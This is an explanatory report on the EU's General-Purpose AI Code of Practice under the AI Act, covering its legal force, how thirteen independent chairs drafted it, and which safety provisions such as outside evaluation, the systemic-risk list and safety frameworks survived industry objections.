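# Safety Researchers' Time Spent Drafting Standards and Codes of Practice for AI

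## What are standards and codes of practice, and when do they bind AI developers?

Standards and codes of practice for artificial intelligence describe how companies should build, test and release AI systems responsibly, in more detail than a statute normally does. Public officials, standards bodies and invited experts write them. Some of these experts are AI safety researchers, whose main work is technical or governance research on preventing harm from AI systems. A number of these researchers have spent months on such documents, most visibly on the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice ("the Code"), published on 10 July 2025.

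Drafting takes time away from research, so it matters how much legal force the finished text has. A company can ignore some standards and codes without legal consequences, but if it ignores others, it has to satisfy a regulator some other way. Most of the difference comes from the EU's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages.

### From advice to obligation

National guidance consists of recommendations that one country's government or public institute issues, usually without legal force of their own. Examples include the British government's paper on emerging processes for frontier AI safety and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's risk management framework.

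A technical standard is a document in which a standards body records agreed requirements or methods, such as those for running a risk management process. National standards bodies send experts to SC 42, the joint AI subcommittee of the international bodies ISO and IEC.

A harmonised standard is one that the European standards bodies write at the request of the European Commission, the EU's executive, which then cites it in the EU's Official Journal. JTC 21, a joint committee of the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, is mainly responsible for writing the ones for AI.

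Under the AI Act, a code of practice is a text that companies may sign to show how they comply with certain duties in the Act. Article 56 puts the AI Office, a body within the European Commission, in charge of getting such codes written. Thirteen independent experts wrote the first code. A second, on marking AI-generated content, appeared in June 2026, according to the Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content*.

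| Instrument | A developer who follows it | A developer who ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| National guidance | gains no formal legal protection | breaks no law |
| International technical standard | can reassure customers, often with a certificate | breaks no law, but may lose contracts that call for it |
| Code of practice under the AI Act | can use it to demonstrate compliance | must show other adequate means of compliance |
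| Harmonised standard | benefits from a presumption that it meets the requirements the standard covers | must show compliance some other way |
| The AI Act itself | meets its legal duty | risks corrective orders and fines |

The Commission can also issue guidelines on how it interprets the Act, and write common specifications that can substitute for missing standards.

### One duty, from the Act to the regulator

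The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, which can do a wide range of tasks, as large language models can. Article 53 requires every provider of such a model to draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale risks from the most capable general-purpose models.

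The initial test for systemic risk is whether a model's training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. In *From Code to Compliance*, a policy brief for the European think tank interface, Soder and Prović (2025) noted that the Code's drafters expected to cover 5 to 15 providers at any one time, whereas about 33 models exceeded the threshold at the time. They call this a notable discrepancy, but it is probably smaller than it looks, since one provider can have several models.

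The central duty, in Article 55(1)(b), is for providers to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level, including their sources" (text from the law firm Mishcon de Reya's website). The article does not list any tests or give a figure for how much risk is too much.

The Code's Safety and Security chapter sets out a procedure for this. A signatory, meaning a company that has signed the Code and says it will use it to show compliance, must write a Safety and Security Framework, a risk management protocol that fixes in advance the thresholds beyond which a risk is unacceptable. At set milestones in a model's development, the company must identify and analyse the risks, using methods such as capability evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave). It then compares the results with its thresholds and decides whether to go ahead, add safeguards or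 stop.

Suppose a company is training a model that might help intruders break into computer networks. Its framework would describe the level of hacking skill at which the model becomes too dangerous to release without extra protection, and would name the people responsible for checking. At one milestone, testers find the model just short of that level. Because tests can understate a model's abilities, the company allows a safety margin and treats the threshold as reached. It adds safeguards, tests again, and records all of this in a Safety and Security Model Report, which goes to the AI Office at release or shortly afterwards. OpenAI and Anthropic had roughly similar internal policies before the Code existed. Soder and Prović read the Code as mirroring these policies and making them more specific, for example by requiring thresholds to be set beforehand.

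The AI Office makes the final check. Its officials can read the report, question the company, request more documents and get access to the model to evaluate it themselves. The European Commission has adopted an implementing regulation on how these evaluations work, including how it selects independent experts to take part. Outside researchers can therefore help write the measures and later test a model on the Commission's behalf.

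The Code still leaves a good deal vague. Soder and Prović point out that it calls for "state of the art" mitigations without describing which ones. It is much more specific about what a company must document, when, and for whom. The company, and then the AI Office, must judge whether a given safeguard is good enough, and they may disagree.

### Presumption of conformity and demonstrating compliance

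Under Article 55(2) of the Act, providers may rely on a code of practice "to demonstrate compliance" until a harmonised standard exists (activeMind.legal, *Article 55*). Only following a harmonised standard gives them a presumption of conformity, the legal assumption that they meet the requirements the standard covers. Commentators sometimes write that signing the Code also gives a company this presumption, but the wording of the Act does not support that.

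The legislators have since removed most of the remaining doubt. In July 2026 they amended the AI Act through the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), and in recital 41 they explained that codes have "limited legal effect, and in particular do not grant a presumption of conformity". A recital creates no duty of its own, but this one is probably the best evidence of what the legislators meant.

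The distinction matters in a dispute. Suppose the AI Office suspects that a model's safeguards are inadequate. If the provider follows a harmonised standard that covers the point, the Office must presume that the provider complies unless it finds grounds to overturn that presumption. If the provider has instead signed the Code and kept every commitment in it, the Office weighs this as evidence of compliance, perhaps very good evidence, but does not have to presume compliance. A provider that does neither has to explain what it does instead and persuade the Commission that this is adequate.

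The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. It adds that xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so xAI must prove its compliance on transparency and copyright by other means. Meta and the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek are not on the list.

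Companies still have reasons to sign the Code. The Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty than it offers companies that prove compliance in other ways. It has also announced that its enforcement for signatories will focus on whether they keep to the Code, and that it may count their commitments in their favour when setting a fine. Companies outside the Code can expect more requests for information. Soder and Prović concluded that the Code would most likely be the practical route for most providers. For a large developer, these benefits probably matter more than the lack of a presumption of conformity, but they depend on the Commission's enforcement policy, which it can change more easily than the Act.

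The Omnibus also lowered the ceiling on what the Code can become. In its original form Article 56(6) allowed the Commission to approve a code by a formal legal act and give it "general validity" throughout the Union. Nobody had settled what that would mean, but on one reading it would have made the Code the only accepted route to compliance, even for companies that had refused to sign. The new Article 56(6) drops the power. The Commission now assesses whether a code covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55, taking account of the opinion of the AI Board (the representatives of the member states), and publishes the result. The Code had already passed an adequacy assessment of this sort in August 2025, so signatories can rely on it. (Recital 41 bases this reliance partly on Article 54(2), which deals with companies' representatives in the EU. Presumably the legislators meant Article 55(2).)

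A harmonised standard for general-purpose models would take precedence over the Code, and Article 55(2) lets providers rely on a code only until such a standard is published. No such standard is close, and the Commission had not requested one in the months before June 2026, while the second code was still being prepared. The Omnibus requires the Commission to request further standards "without undue delay", but these cover high-risk AI systems in regulated products such as medical devices.

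### Why the legislators left the detail to others

Soder and Prović write that regulators of fast-moving technology face a familiar problem, because precise rules go out of date before anyone applies them and vague rules leave companies unsure what is required. The legislators chose broad duties and looked for another way to specify the details. Under European product law, harmonised standards would normally do this, but they can take years to write, and the duties for general-purpose models were due to apply on 2 August 2025.

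Politics played a part too. The Commission's original 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose models because it predated ChatGPT by a year and a half. In November 2023, while Parliament and the member states were negotiating such rules, France, Germany and Italy circulated a paper opposing "un-tested norms" for these models and proposing codes of conduct for the time being. Negotiators then added codes of practice to the text in the closing negotiations, although neither Parliament nor the member states had included them in their opening positions. The Act set a deadline of 2 May 2025 for the first code and let the Commission impose common rules if the process failed.

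The AI Office, not the legislators, decided to have researchers draft the code. Article 56 gives the main role to model providers, whom the AI Office may invite to take part in drawing up a code, and mentions independent experts only among those who may support the process.

Soder and Prović defend the choice by citing surveys in which 82% of US voters said that technology executives cannot regulate themselves, 63% of respondents thought that government regulators lack an adequate understanding of new technologies, and a majority wanted universities, ethicists and civil society to help set AI standards. These opinions are mostly American, so they do little to explain why the EU's AI Office acted as it did. But they suggest that the public may more readily trust a text by independent experts than one by the companies or officials alone.

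### Dates and powers

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but nobody could enforce them for the first year. The European Commission describes that year as one of information-gathering and "technical compliance dialogues" with providers about how they assess and mitigate systemic risk. Soares (2026) reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that the power to investigate, order corrective measures and impose fines began on 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

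The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The percentage sets the maximum once turnover passes €500 million, as it does for all the large developers, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The AI Office has also opened confidential channels through which employees, and businesses that build on general-purpose models, can report suspected breaches, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

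The Office may not have the staff to use these powers. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report in which Pour Demain, a policy organisation, judged the Office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The Omnibus added a clause under which the Office is to receive "adequate resources", but this is subject to the normal budget procedure, so no sum is guaranteed.

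Harmonised standards are the main route to compliance for high-risk AI systems, which are those in sensitive uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, or in regulated products such as medical devices. The rules for these systems were to apply from 2 August 2026 for the sensitive uses and a year later for the products. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, less than a week before the first of these dates. It postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. In recital 40, the European Parliament and Council gave late standards as one of the reasons, along with late guidance and the slow appointment of national authorities. The postponement does not directly affect the Commission's powers over general-purpose models, as Lawfare noted while the change was still under negotiation. The Code was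 also about ten weeks late, but the start date for the duties it supports did not change.

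## How was the EU Code of Practice drafted, and by whom?

The Act set a deadline of 2 May 2025 for the Code, and the AI Office began looking for people to write it before the Act was in force. On 30 July 2024 the Office published a call for participants and a public consultation on what the Code should contain. Companies, civil society groups and researchers could apply to join the "plenary", a large body that would comment on drafts. Independent experts could also volunteer as chairs or vice-chairs, who would do the writing. Applications closed on 25 August, so applicants had less than four weeks, during the summer holidays, to decide whether to commit much of the next eight months.

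### The plan

The European AI Office's *Call for Expression of Interest* set out a plan to divide the plenary into four working groups. One would cover transparency and copyright. The other three would cover systemic risk, with one on identifying and assessing it, one on technical ways to reduce it, and one on how companies should manage it internally.

The chairs would write a first draft from the consultation responses. The working groups would then meet online to discuss it, and participants would have two weeks to comment in writing. The chairs would revise the draft based on the comments, and the process would repeat. The AI Office expected three of these rounds, with a final text in April 2025.

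The drafting process had different entry conditions for different groups. Companies had to show that they operated in the EU or planned to. Civil society groups had to be present in the EU and represent a wider constituency. Academics and independent experts only had to show expertise in at least one of the topics, for example through publications, and could live anywhere. They took part as individuals, not on behalf of their employers. These rules made it fairly easy for safety researchers to join, including those working in Britain and North America.

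The consultation closed on 18 September 2024 with 427 submissions. Twelve days later, nearly 1,000 people attended the opening plenary online, according to the European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

### The 13 chairs

The AI Office picked 13 people from the volunteers. It looked for expertise, independence and some evidence that they could run a large process, and tried to balance the group by gender and geography.

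| Working group | Name | Role | Affiliation at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, transparency | Nuria Oliver | co-chair | ELLIS Alicante Foundation |
| 1, transparency | Rishi Bommasani | vice-chair | Stanford University |
| 1, copyright | Alexander Peukert | co-chair | Goethe University Frankfurt |
| 1, copyright | Céline Castets-Renard | vice-chair | University of Ottawa |
| 2, risk assessment | Matthias Samwald | chair | Medical University of Vienna |
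| 2, risk assessment | Marta Ziosi | vice-chair | Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative |
| 2, risk assessment | Alexander Zacherl | vice-chair | independent systems designer |
| 3, technical mitigation | Yoshua Bengio | chair | Université de Montréal and Mila |
| 3, technical mitigation | Daniel Privitera | vice-chair | KIRA Center, Berlin |
| 3, technical mitigation | Nitarshan Rajkumar | vice-chair | University of Cambridge |
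| 4, company governance | Marietje Schaake | chair | Stanford University |
| 4, company governance | Markus Anderljung | vice-chair | GovAI, a think tank on AI governance |
| 4, company governance | Anka Reuel | vice-chair | Stanford University |

The nine people in groups 2, 3 and 4 wrote the Safety and Security chapter, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025). Most of them were safety researchers. Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, was the best known. Privitera was lead writer of the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, which 75 experts wrote. Rajkumar had co-founded the British government's AI Safety Institute, and Zacherl had helped build its technical team. Ziosi was already studying standards for frontier AI, so the drafting was unusually close to her research. Schaake was the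 clearest exception, since she had spent ten years as a member of the European Parliament before moving into technology policy.

Rajkumar and Reuel were doctoral students and Ziosi was a postdoctoral researcher, so a third of the safety team was at a career stage when publications probably matter a great deal.

The appointments drew some criticism on grounds of nationality. Digital Watch's *Academics to shape EU GPAI Code of Practice* reports that three members of the European Parliament had already questioned their timing and the chairs' international expertise. MediaLaws' later critique, *The GPAI Code of Practice, a long journey not over yet*, objected that some chairs were neither EU citizens nor attached to EU institutions, which raised the question of foreign influence over EU rules. Ten of the 13 came from the EU, going by the country the Commission listed beside each name. But eight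 of the 13, including five Europeans, worked for institutions in the United States, Britain or Canada. If the AI Office had required chairs to work for EU institutions, it would have lost six of the nine people who wrote the safety chapter.

### Terms of service

The chairs were unpaid, as the AI Office had stated in its call. It asked for "weekly time commitments and intensive working periods" from September 2024 until April 2025, but did not say how many hours a week. It expected a contractor to help with logistics, such as sorting comments and coordinating participants.

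Chairs could not have any financial or other interest that could affect their impartiality, and they had to declare any relevant interests. This rule presumably excluded employees of AI companies, who make up a large share of the available experts.

All of them signed a confidentiality declaration. Until 10 July 2030, five years after publication, they may not disclose details of the drafting without written approval from the AI Office. They can describe the process in general terms, and several have, but outsiders will probably have to wait until then to learn which disputes took the most time or who conceded.

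The job also lasted longer than they had agreed to. The final text came out more than two months after the period for which the AI Office had asked them to be available.

### Three drafts and a final text

The second draft came out sooner after the close of comments than any other draft, so the chairs had the least time to write it.

| Text | Publication | Length | Feedback that the chairs had to work in | Days since that feedback closed |
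|---|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 14 November 2024 | 36 pages | 427 consultation submissions | 57 |
| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | 66 pages | 354 submissions on the first draft | 21 |
| Third draft | 11 March 2025 | four documents, with 61 pages on safety and security alone | 336 submissions on the second draft | 55 |
| Final text | 10 July 2025 | three chapters | comments on the third draft | 102 |

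The submission counts come from the chairs' opening statement in the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

Participants had two weeks to comment on the first draft, until 28 November. One response, Hyperdimensional's *On the EU AI Code of Practice*, praised the draft for raising many of the most important questions in AI governance but complained that in many places it only hinted at answers. This is not surprising, since the chairs had produced the draft within seven weeks of the opening plenary.

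The chairs then had three weeks to read 354 submissions and write the next version. That is about 17 submissions a day with no days off, though they could divide the reading. The text still nearly doubled in length. In their opening statement to the second draft, the chairs mentioned the "short timeframe" and said they had concentrated on clarifications and essential details.

The next round began over Christmas. The working group meetings started on 13 January 2025 with Bengio's group on technical mitigation, before written comments were due on 15 January, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The timetable in the Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed workshops with model providers and a meeting with member states' representatives in the week of 20 January, followed by a plenary on 27 January to sum up the round.

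After that the process slowed down. *AI Compliance or Bureaucratic Burden*, by the lawyers Ehle and Storm, attributes the third draft's delay to the working groups' request for extra time, and notes that it coincided with reports of serious criticism from companies whose signatures the Commission wanted. When the draft appeared in March, it had 18 commitments, 16 of which applied only to models with systemic risk. The chairs warned that it still lacked the clarity and coherence they expected of the final version, and that they would need more time to consult outsiders and deliberate among themselves. Participants had until 30 March to comment, but the round's closing plenary was on 28 March, so some comments must have arrived after the discussion meant to address them.

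The final text came out on 10 July, after the statutory deadline of 2 May, with 12 commitments instead of 18. The AI Office had originally planned three rounds of feedback, counting from the first draft, and held four, counting the initial consultation. No fourth draft was published, so participants who had followed every round saw the last three months of changes only when the final text became public.

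Part of the difficulty was that nobody was in charge of the whole document. The AI Office had intended to appoint one chair to coordinate the four groups and consolidate their drafts, but it never did. The groups' work diverged, and by the third draft the sections clearly differed in style. Two law professors had written the copyright section in dense legal language, while the safety section had drawings, a glossary and explanatory notes. The final Code consists of three chapters by separate teams, which made it easier for the Commission to let xAI sign only one of them.

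### Who decided what went in

The 13 chairs had unusual power over the Code's wording. Committees that write European standards are supposed to reach consensus, but the chairs did not have to. They could adopt a rule that most participants disliked, and according to Peukert, who co-chaired the copyright work, they did. He knows of no other non-legislative EU instrument that the authorities have let independent experts draft in this way.

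The AI Office chose the chairs, set the consultation questions, ran the timetable and gave legal advice. It kept one subject for itself, the template that companies must use to summarise their training data, although Article 56 lists this as a topic for a code. It also added a note to the second draft saying that the chairs' thoughts on the meaning of "systemic risk" might belong in the Office's own guidelines. The European Parliament had a hearing in every round, even though Article 56 does not mention it. Member states had less influence, mainly because the AI Board and its subgroup on general-purpose models started work only at the end of 2024. National authorities had none because they were not yet functioning.

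The most important limit on the chairs was that the code would be of little use unless companies signed it and the Commission and the AI Board found it adequate. The signatures and findings of adequacy came within about three weeks of publication, and Peukert infers that the final text must already have respected the red lines of every important party. This seems right, and it means that the chairs were most free to overrule participants other than the large developers and the Commission.

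An ordinary participant had much less influence. MediaLaws describes four ways to contribute after the first draft. A participant could:

- answer polls during the online meetings;
- ask to speak, with ten speakers selected in advance for each meeting;
- type questions into an online form;
- fill in a questionnaire on the draft.

Working group members did not write any of the text. Each group had around 300 members, so about 3% could speak at any one meeting.

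Written comments were therefore the main route, and some organisations put a lot of work into them. Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies, academics and civil society groups, joined all four working groups and commented on several drafts. According to its *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice*, most of its recommendations made it into the final Code. This is the organisation's own assessment, and it does not show that the comments changed what the chairs wrote. Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available AI models, had less success. Its *EU AI Act*, a set of comments on the third draft, repeated an objection the company had made to the first, that the list of systemic risks, which included loss of control and harmful manipulation, was too vague to measure and would shut out smaller developers.

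MediaLaws also points out that the schedule suited organisations with staff to spare. Someone with a full-time job or young children could not easily read and comment on 66 pages over the holidays, and neither could a safety researcher with no policy team.

### The workshops for model providers

Before each new draft, the chairs also met the companies that build general-purpose models, without the other participants. The first of these workshops took place on 23 October 2024, three weeks before the first draft. The European Commission said it held them because the Code is mainly addressed to these providers (*First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers*, 2024). In *The EU Code of Practice* (2025), Siméon Campos, who runs the AI risk management organisation SaferAI, counted more than ten workshops over the whole process. He considered them a sensible way to take the developers' views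 into account.

Many participants criticised the drafting process. MediaLaws argues that giving companies their own sessions, while leaving out civil society, academics and the people AI affects, cast doubt on the neutrality of the whole exercise. The Open Data Institute's *Can the EU Code of Practice improve AI transparency* makes a narrower complaint, that engagement in the last round centred on the companies and that this may have weakened the standard. Tech Policy Press' *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* accuses a small number of American firms of pressing the Commission to put their interests ahead of the views of 1,000 stakeholders.

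Peukert has defended the arrangement by citing Article 56(3), under which providers "participate in the drawing-up" of a code and others "may support the process". Only providers have to comply with the duties in question, only they can sign the Code, and they know best how their models work. The chairs were also free to meet separately with anyone who asked.

His legal argument is sound, but it doesn't explain why only the companies could have workshops, since a workshop for civil society groups would also have been a way to "support the process". The AI Office did promise to share minutes of the provider sessions with the whole plenary, so other participants could learn afterwards what the companies had said, though they could not respond during the sessions.

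Goethe University Frankfurt's *List of meetings held by Professor Peukert* gives some evidence about the separate meetings. It covers everything he did as co-chair outside the official sessions. Nine of the 34 entries are meetings with technology companies such as OpenAI, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft. Five are with organisations that hold copyrights, including a German news agency and a body representing music publishers, and one is with the Open Future Foundation, a civil society organisation. Outsiders could therefore get a meeting, and MediaLaws overstates its case in claiming that there were no such meetings. But they had to know that they could ask and have someone free to attend, and the large companies used the opportunity most. Peukert's list covers only copyright, where rights holders are well organised. Groups worried about, for example, loss of control over AI systems have no comparable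 trade bodies, so the balance of meetings on safety may have been different.

### How much work it was

The same list is also one of the few concrete records of what the job involved. Peukert's 34 meetings ran from 8 November 2024 to 27 June 2025, and he travelled for eight of them, to cities including Athens, Paris and Glasgow. The meetings were unevenly spread, with 12 extra meetings between 16 January and 26 February 2025, while the chairs were revising the second draft. Six fell between 16 and 29 January, in the same weeks as the working group sessions, the provider workshops and the plenary.

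All this work was for a single duty, the copyright policy in Article 53(1)(c), and Peukert shared the drafting with a vice-chair. The safety chapter was much longer but had nine drafters, so each of them could have had more or fewer meetings than Peukert. The log also leaves out time spent reading submissions and writing the text, which probably took far longer than the meetings.

Accounts from the safety side are less specific. Campos spoke of "10 months of pretty intense drafting". The chairs mentioned a lack of time in their statements with the second and third drafts, and the request for more time before the third draft suggests that they were already stretched by early 2025. The process took place almost entirely online, often at short notice, with people in time zones from California to central Europe. Working online saved the chairs most of the travel but also made it easier for the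 AI Office to add meetings.

Researchers who only commented could choose how much to do. Answering a single questionnaire on one section might take an afternoon. An organisation that joined all four groups and answered every draft needed someone working on it at least part-time for most of a year. Campos mentions the evaluation group METR and the research institute RAND among the organisations that took part. The AI Office did not pay participants either, so their employers or funders bore the cost.

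### Later requests for experts

The AI Office still needed outside experts after the Code was drafted. The Act also provides for a scientific panel to advise the Commission and national authorities on enforcement. It has 60 members, according to MedUni Vienna's *Matthias Samwald appointed to the EU AI Act's Scientific Panel*, and one of them is Samwald, who led the working group on risk assessment. The panel's tasks include identifying systemic risks from the most capable models and developing methods to evaluate them. This work is closer to research than drafting is, and it could overlap considerably with what people who work on evaluations already do. The same is true of the work done by experts the Commission can appoint to help test particular models.

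The second code of practice, on marking and labelling AI-generated content, was published in June 2026. The AI Office had announced that it would follow essentially the same drafting method as for the first, with independent experts in charge of the text. Most of the duties behind the code apply from 2 August 2026, according to the Austrian regulator for broadcasting and telecommunications (RTR, 2026). Providers of generative systems already on the market have until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output. Marking and labelling is further from most safety researchers' work than systemic risk is, so this code probably took up less of their time.

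The AI Office expects to review the first Code at least every two years, so the next review should come by the summer of 2027. The Office could then ask for volunteers again, and the nine people who wrote the safety chapter are the best able to revise it.

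## What did researchers change in the EU Code and in developers' conduct?

Crediting the nine chairs who wrote the Safety and Security chapter with everything in it would overstate their influence, because the big developers already had safety policies, the AI Act already set out the duties, and any other experts would have started from the same material. A better measure is the chairs' counterfactual influence, meaning the difference between the adopted text and the text that would have existed without them. That difference can't be observed directly, but the successive drafts give some clues, because they show what the chairs asked for and how much of it survived objections.

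### A fixed share of engineering hours

The chairs made their most unusual proposals in December 2024, when *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2024) attached "potential" key performance indicators (KPIs) to many of the measures. Most were numerical targets, and several concerned how much effort a company should put into safety.

| What a company would have measured | Target |
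|---|---|
| Engineering hours on drawing out a model's abilities in tests for the highest risk tiers, relative to its largest non-safety project | 75% |
| The same hours for lower risk tiers | 33% |
| Staff hours on exploratory safety research, out of all research hours | 10% (none for small companies or those that release only open-source models) |
| Highest-tier evaluations that count as state of the art | 80% |
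| Highest-tier evaluations that someone has reproduced | 50% |
| Outside parties with whom it has shared guidance on collecting evidence | 10 (none for small companies) |

The two targets for engineering hours concern what evaluators call elicitation, which means getting a model to show the most it can do. A tester who asks a model once, without giving it any tools, may conclude that it can't write a working computer virus, even though a patient attacker could get it to write one. For the most severe risks, the chairs wanted companies to put roughly as much effort into elicitation as into their leading non-safety research. If a company's largest non-safety project took 20,000 engineering hours, the target for the highest risk tiers would have been 15,000. The wording didn't specify whether this target applied to each evaluation or to all of them together, which would have greatly affected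 the cost.

The 10% target for exploratory research could have mattered even more. A company with 500 full-time researchers would have had to devote the equivalent of 50 of them to open-ended work on what might go wrong with its models. The nine safety chairs together spent at most seven and a half years of labour, an estimate that assumes they all worked full-time for ten months. If the target had led even a few large companies to do this, it would have added many times that much research time, though some of them were presumably doing part of this work already.

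Microsoft objected to the hours targets, arguing that committing to "a specific percentage of engineering hours" would lock in current risk assessment methods and discourage companies from developing better ones, including tools that automate the work. It made this argument in a two-page paper, *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft* (2025). The paper names no author, but the German parliament's lobbying register attributes it to Microsoft's German subsidiary, which sent it to the country's economics ministry on 10 February 2025 (Lobbyregister's *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2025)).

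The objection has some force, because a company that automated most of its testing would need fewer hours and would score worse, even if its tests had improved. The chairs had set out to avoid "unnecessary use of proxy terms or metrics", and hours are a proxy for good testing. But hours are easy to count, and there is no agreed way to measure whether a company has tried hard enough to find a dangerous ability.

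A month later, in the third draft, which the European Commission published on 11 March, the chairs dropped all the KPIs and told readers not to expect any in the final Code. They wrote that they had "sharpened the reporting Commitments" instead. Microsoft can't be given sole credit for this, because the chairs had called the KPIs preliminary from the start and had heard from hundreds of others, and Microsoft had addressed this paper to a ministry. The final Code kept the softer language that had surrounded the numbers. Companies must give their evaluators adequate computing power, staff and engineering support, though each company decides in the first instance what is adequate.

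### External evaluation

Under the chairs' first draft, signatories would ensure "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment" of models with systemic risk, for example by the AI Office and outside evaluators. The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large-scale models in first draft* pointed out that the AI Act does not provide for such tests. The researchers probably went further beyond the law in this clause than in any other.

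The chairs reported in the second draft that some participants wanted stricter requirements, while others wanted outside assessment to be entirely voluntary. The model providers said that few organisations could yet do the assessments, that these might be unnecessary and burdensome, and that the clause could become a "de facto pre-approval regime".

In response, the chairs narrowed the requirement. Under the December text, a company needed an outside assessment of a given risk only if it could not show that its model added no risk beyond that of models already on the EU market, or if it lacked the expertise to do the assessment itself. A company that had searched in good faith and found no qualified assessor could rely on its own staff if it explained why. A company could also reject an assessor's conclusions if it recorded the disagreement. The results were due only with the model report,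 at release, and the chairs noted this to reassure companies worried about pre-approval.

interface's *Position Statement* (2025), published nine days after the third draft, called the question "fiercely contested" and argued that the Code needed stringent third-party assessments to live up to its promise.

The final text, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), still requires outside evaluation, with two exemptions. A company is exempt if its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies with the Code, or if it cannot find qualified evaluators.

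This looks stricter than the December version, but the two are close in substance. In both, a company can avoid outside testing mainly by showing that its model is no more dangerous than an existing one. The final version adds the requirement that the existing model must have been through the Code's own process, but it is looser in that a lack of in-house expertise no longer triggers an outside assessment by itself. In December, similarity depended on whether "the majority of AI safety researchers" would expect two models to have a very similar risk profile. It now depends on things like benchmark scores.

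Torchio and Goodger (2025) welcomed the clause in *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, a policy brief for the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank. They acknowledge that the "similarly safe" exemption may cause concern, but they think companies want their new models to look different from the old ones, which could make outside assessment normal in practice. That may be optimistic, because a company can tell customers that a model is a breakthrough and tell the AI Office that it is much like the last one, and different people would write the two documents.

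Even so, this is the best evidence that the researchers' presence changed the text. The Act does not require these evaluations, the companies objected in every round, and providers writing their own code would very likely have left them optional. In its February paper, Microsoft wanted the Code to recognise "a variety of approaches" to outside assessment after release, such as bug bounties, and objected to giving evaluators "non-restrictive" access. The final Code gives outside evaluators free access to the most capable versions of a model, according to Torchio and Goodger.

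### The list of systemic risks

The chairs also had to decide which dangers every company must look for. The first draft had six systemic risks. By December there were five:

- cyber offence;
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
- large-scale harmful manipulation;
- large-scale illegal discrimination;
- loss of human oversight, which included AI systems that speed up AI research itself.

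A longer list of "additional risks for consideration" covered such matters as privacy, major accidents and child sexual abuse material.

Torchio and Goodger report that critics strongly objected to this division into two tiers because the Act does not rank systemic risks in this way. They add that it made large-scale discrimination optional, but the December text lists discrimination as one of the five main risks. The third draft removed it from the main list, and critics then accused the chairs of putting corporate interests above human rights. Developers objected for different reasons. Hugging Face, for example, called the risks too vague to measure.

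Under the final chapter, every signatory must assess four risks: cyber offence, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Companies must also consider a wider set of possible harms and decide whether any is systemic for their model. Torchio and Goodger describe this as the end of the hierarchy, and they welcome the fact that companies now have to analyse risks to mental health, for example. But the four named risks still rank above the others, because a company cannot decide that they do not apply. Discrimination is not one of the four, and Torchio and Goodger want the AI Office to add it when it revises the Code.

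In December the chairs explained that they had chosen the list's risks from those that major international documents already recognised, and they gave the interim International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI as one of four examples. Bengio chaired that report and Privitera was its lead writer, so two of the nine drafters had just spent months summarising the evidence on these same risks.

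Officials working only from recital 110 of the Act would probably have produced a similar list without the researchers, since the recital already mentioned weapons, cyberattacks, models that copy themselves and problems of control, along with bias and discrimination. If anything, the researchers' influence appears in what came off the main list, including discrimination. The four remaining risks are the ones that safety researchers study most, while discrimination is a central subject for a different group of academics and campaigners, who had fewer seats among the chairs. Legal caution may explain the change just as well, since the Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the most capable models, and even quite simple systems can discriminate.

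### Safety frameworks and model reports

The requirement that each company have a written safety framework caused the least conflict, and its existence probably depended least on the researchers. The evaluation group METR had promoted the idea in 2023, and many of the largest developers had promised to publish such policies under the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, an agreement with governments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. The chairs cited those commitments in the second draft.

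The researchers added details about what each company's framework had to contain. The December text required the framework to name a level of risk that the company considered unacceptable, say what the company would do as a model approached that level, include a safety margin, and estimate when the company expected to reach levels it had not yet reached. The final chapter includes all of these in some form. For protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, the chairs borrowed a benchmark from the research institute RAND. They set the minimum at the level meant to stop well-resourced criminals and insiders, and only encouraged companies to prepare for attacks by states. Microsoft objected that the detailed list of security measures was too prescriptive.

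The objections did not always weaken safety. The first draft required a model report to match the documents a company had used internally when it decided to release the model. Some respondents warned that legal departments would then insist on approving research before staff could look into systemic risks. The chairs removed the requirement and asked for the company's reasoning instead. This was probably a good change, since a rule meant to improve safety should not discourage employees from investigating dangers.

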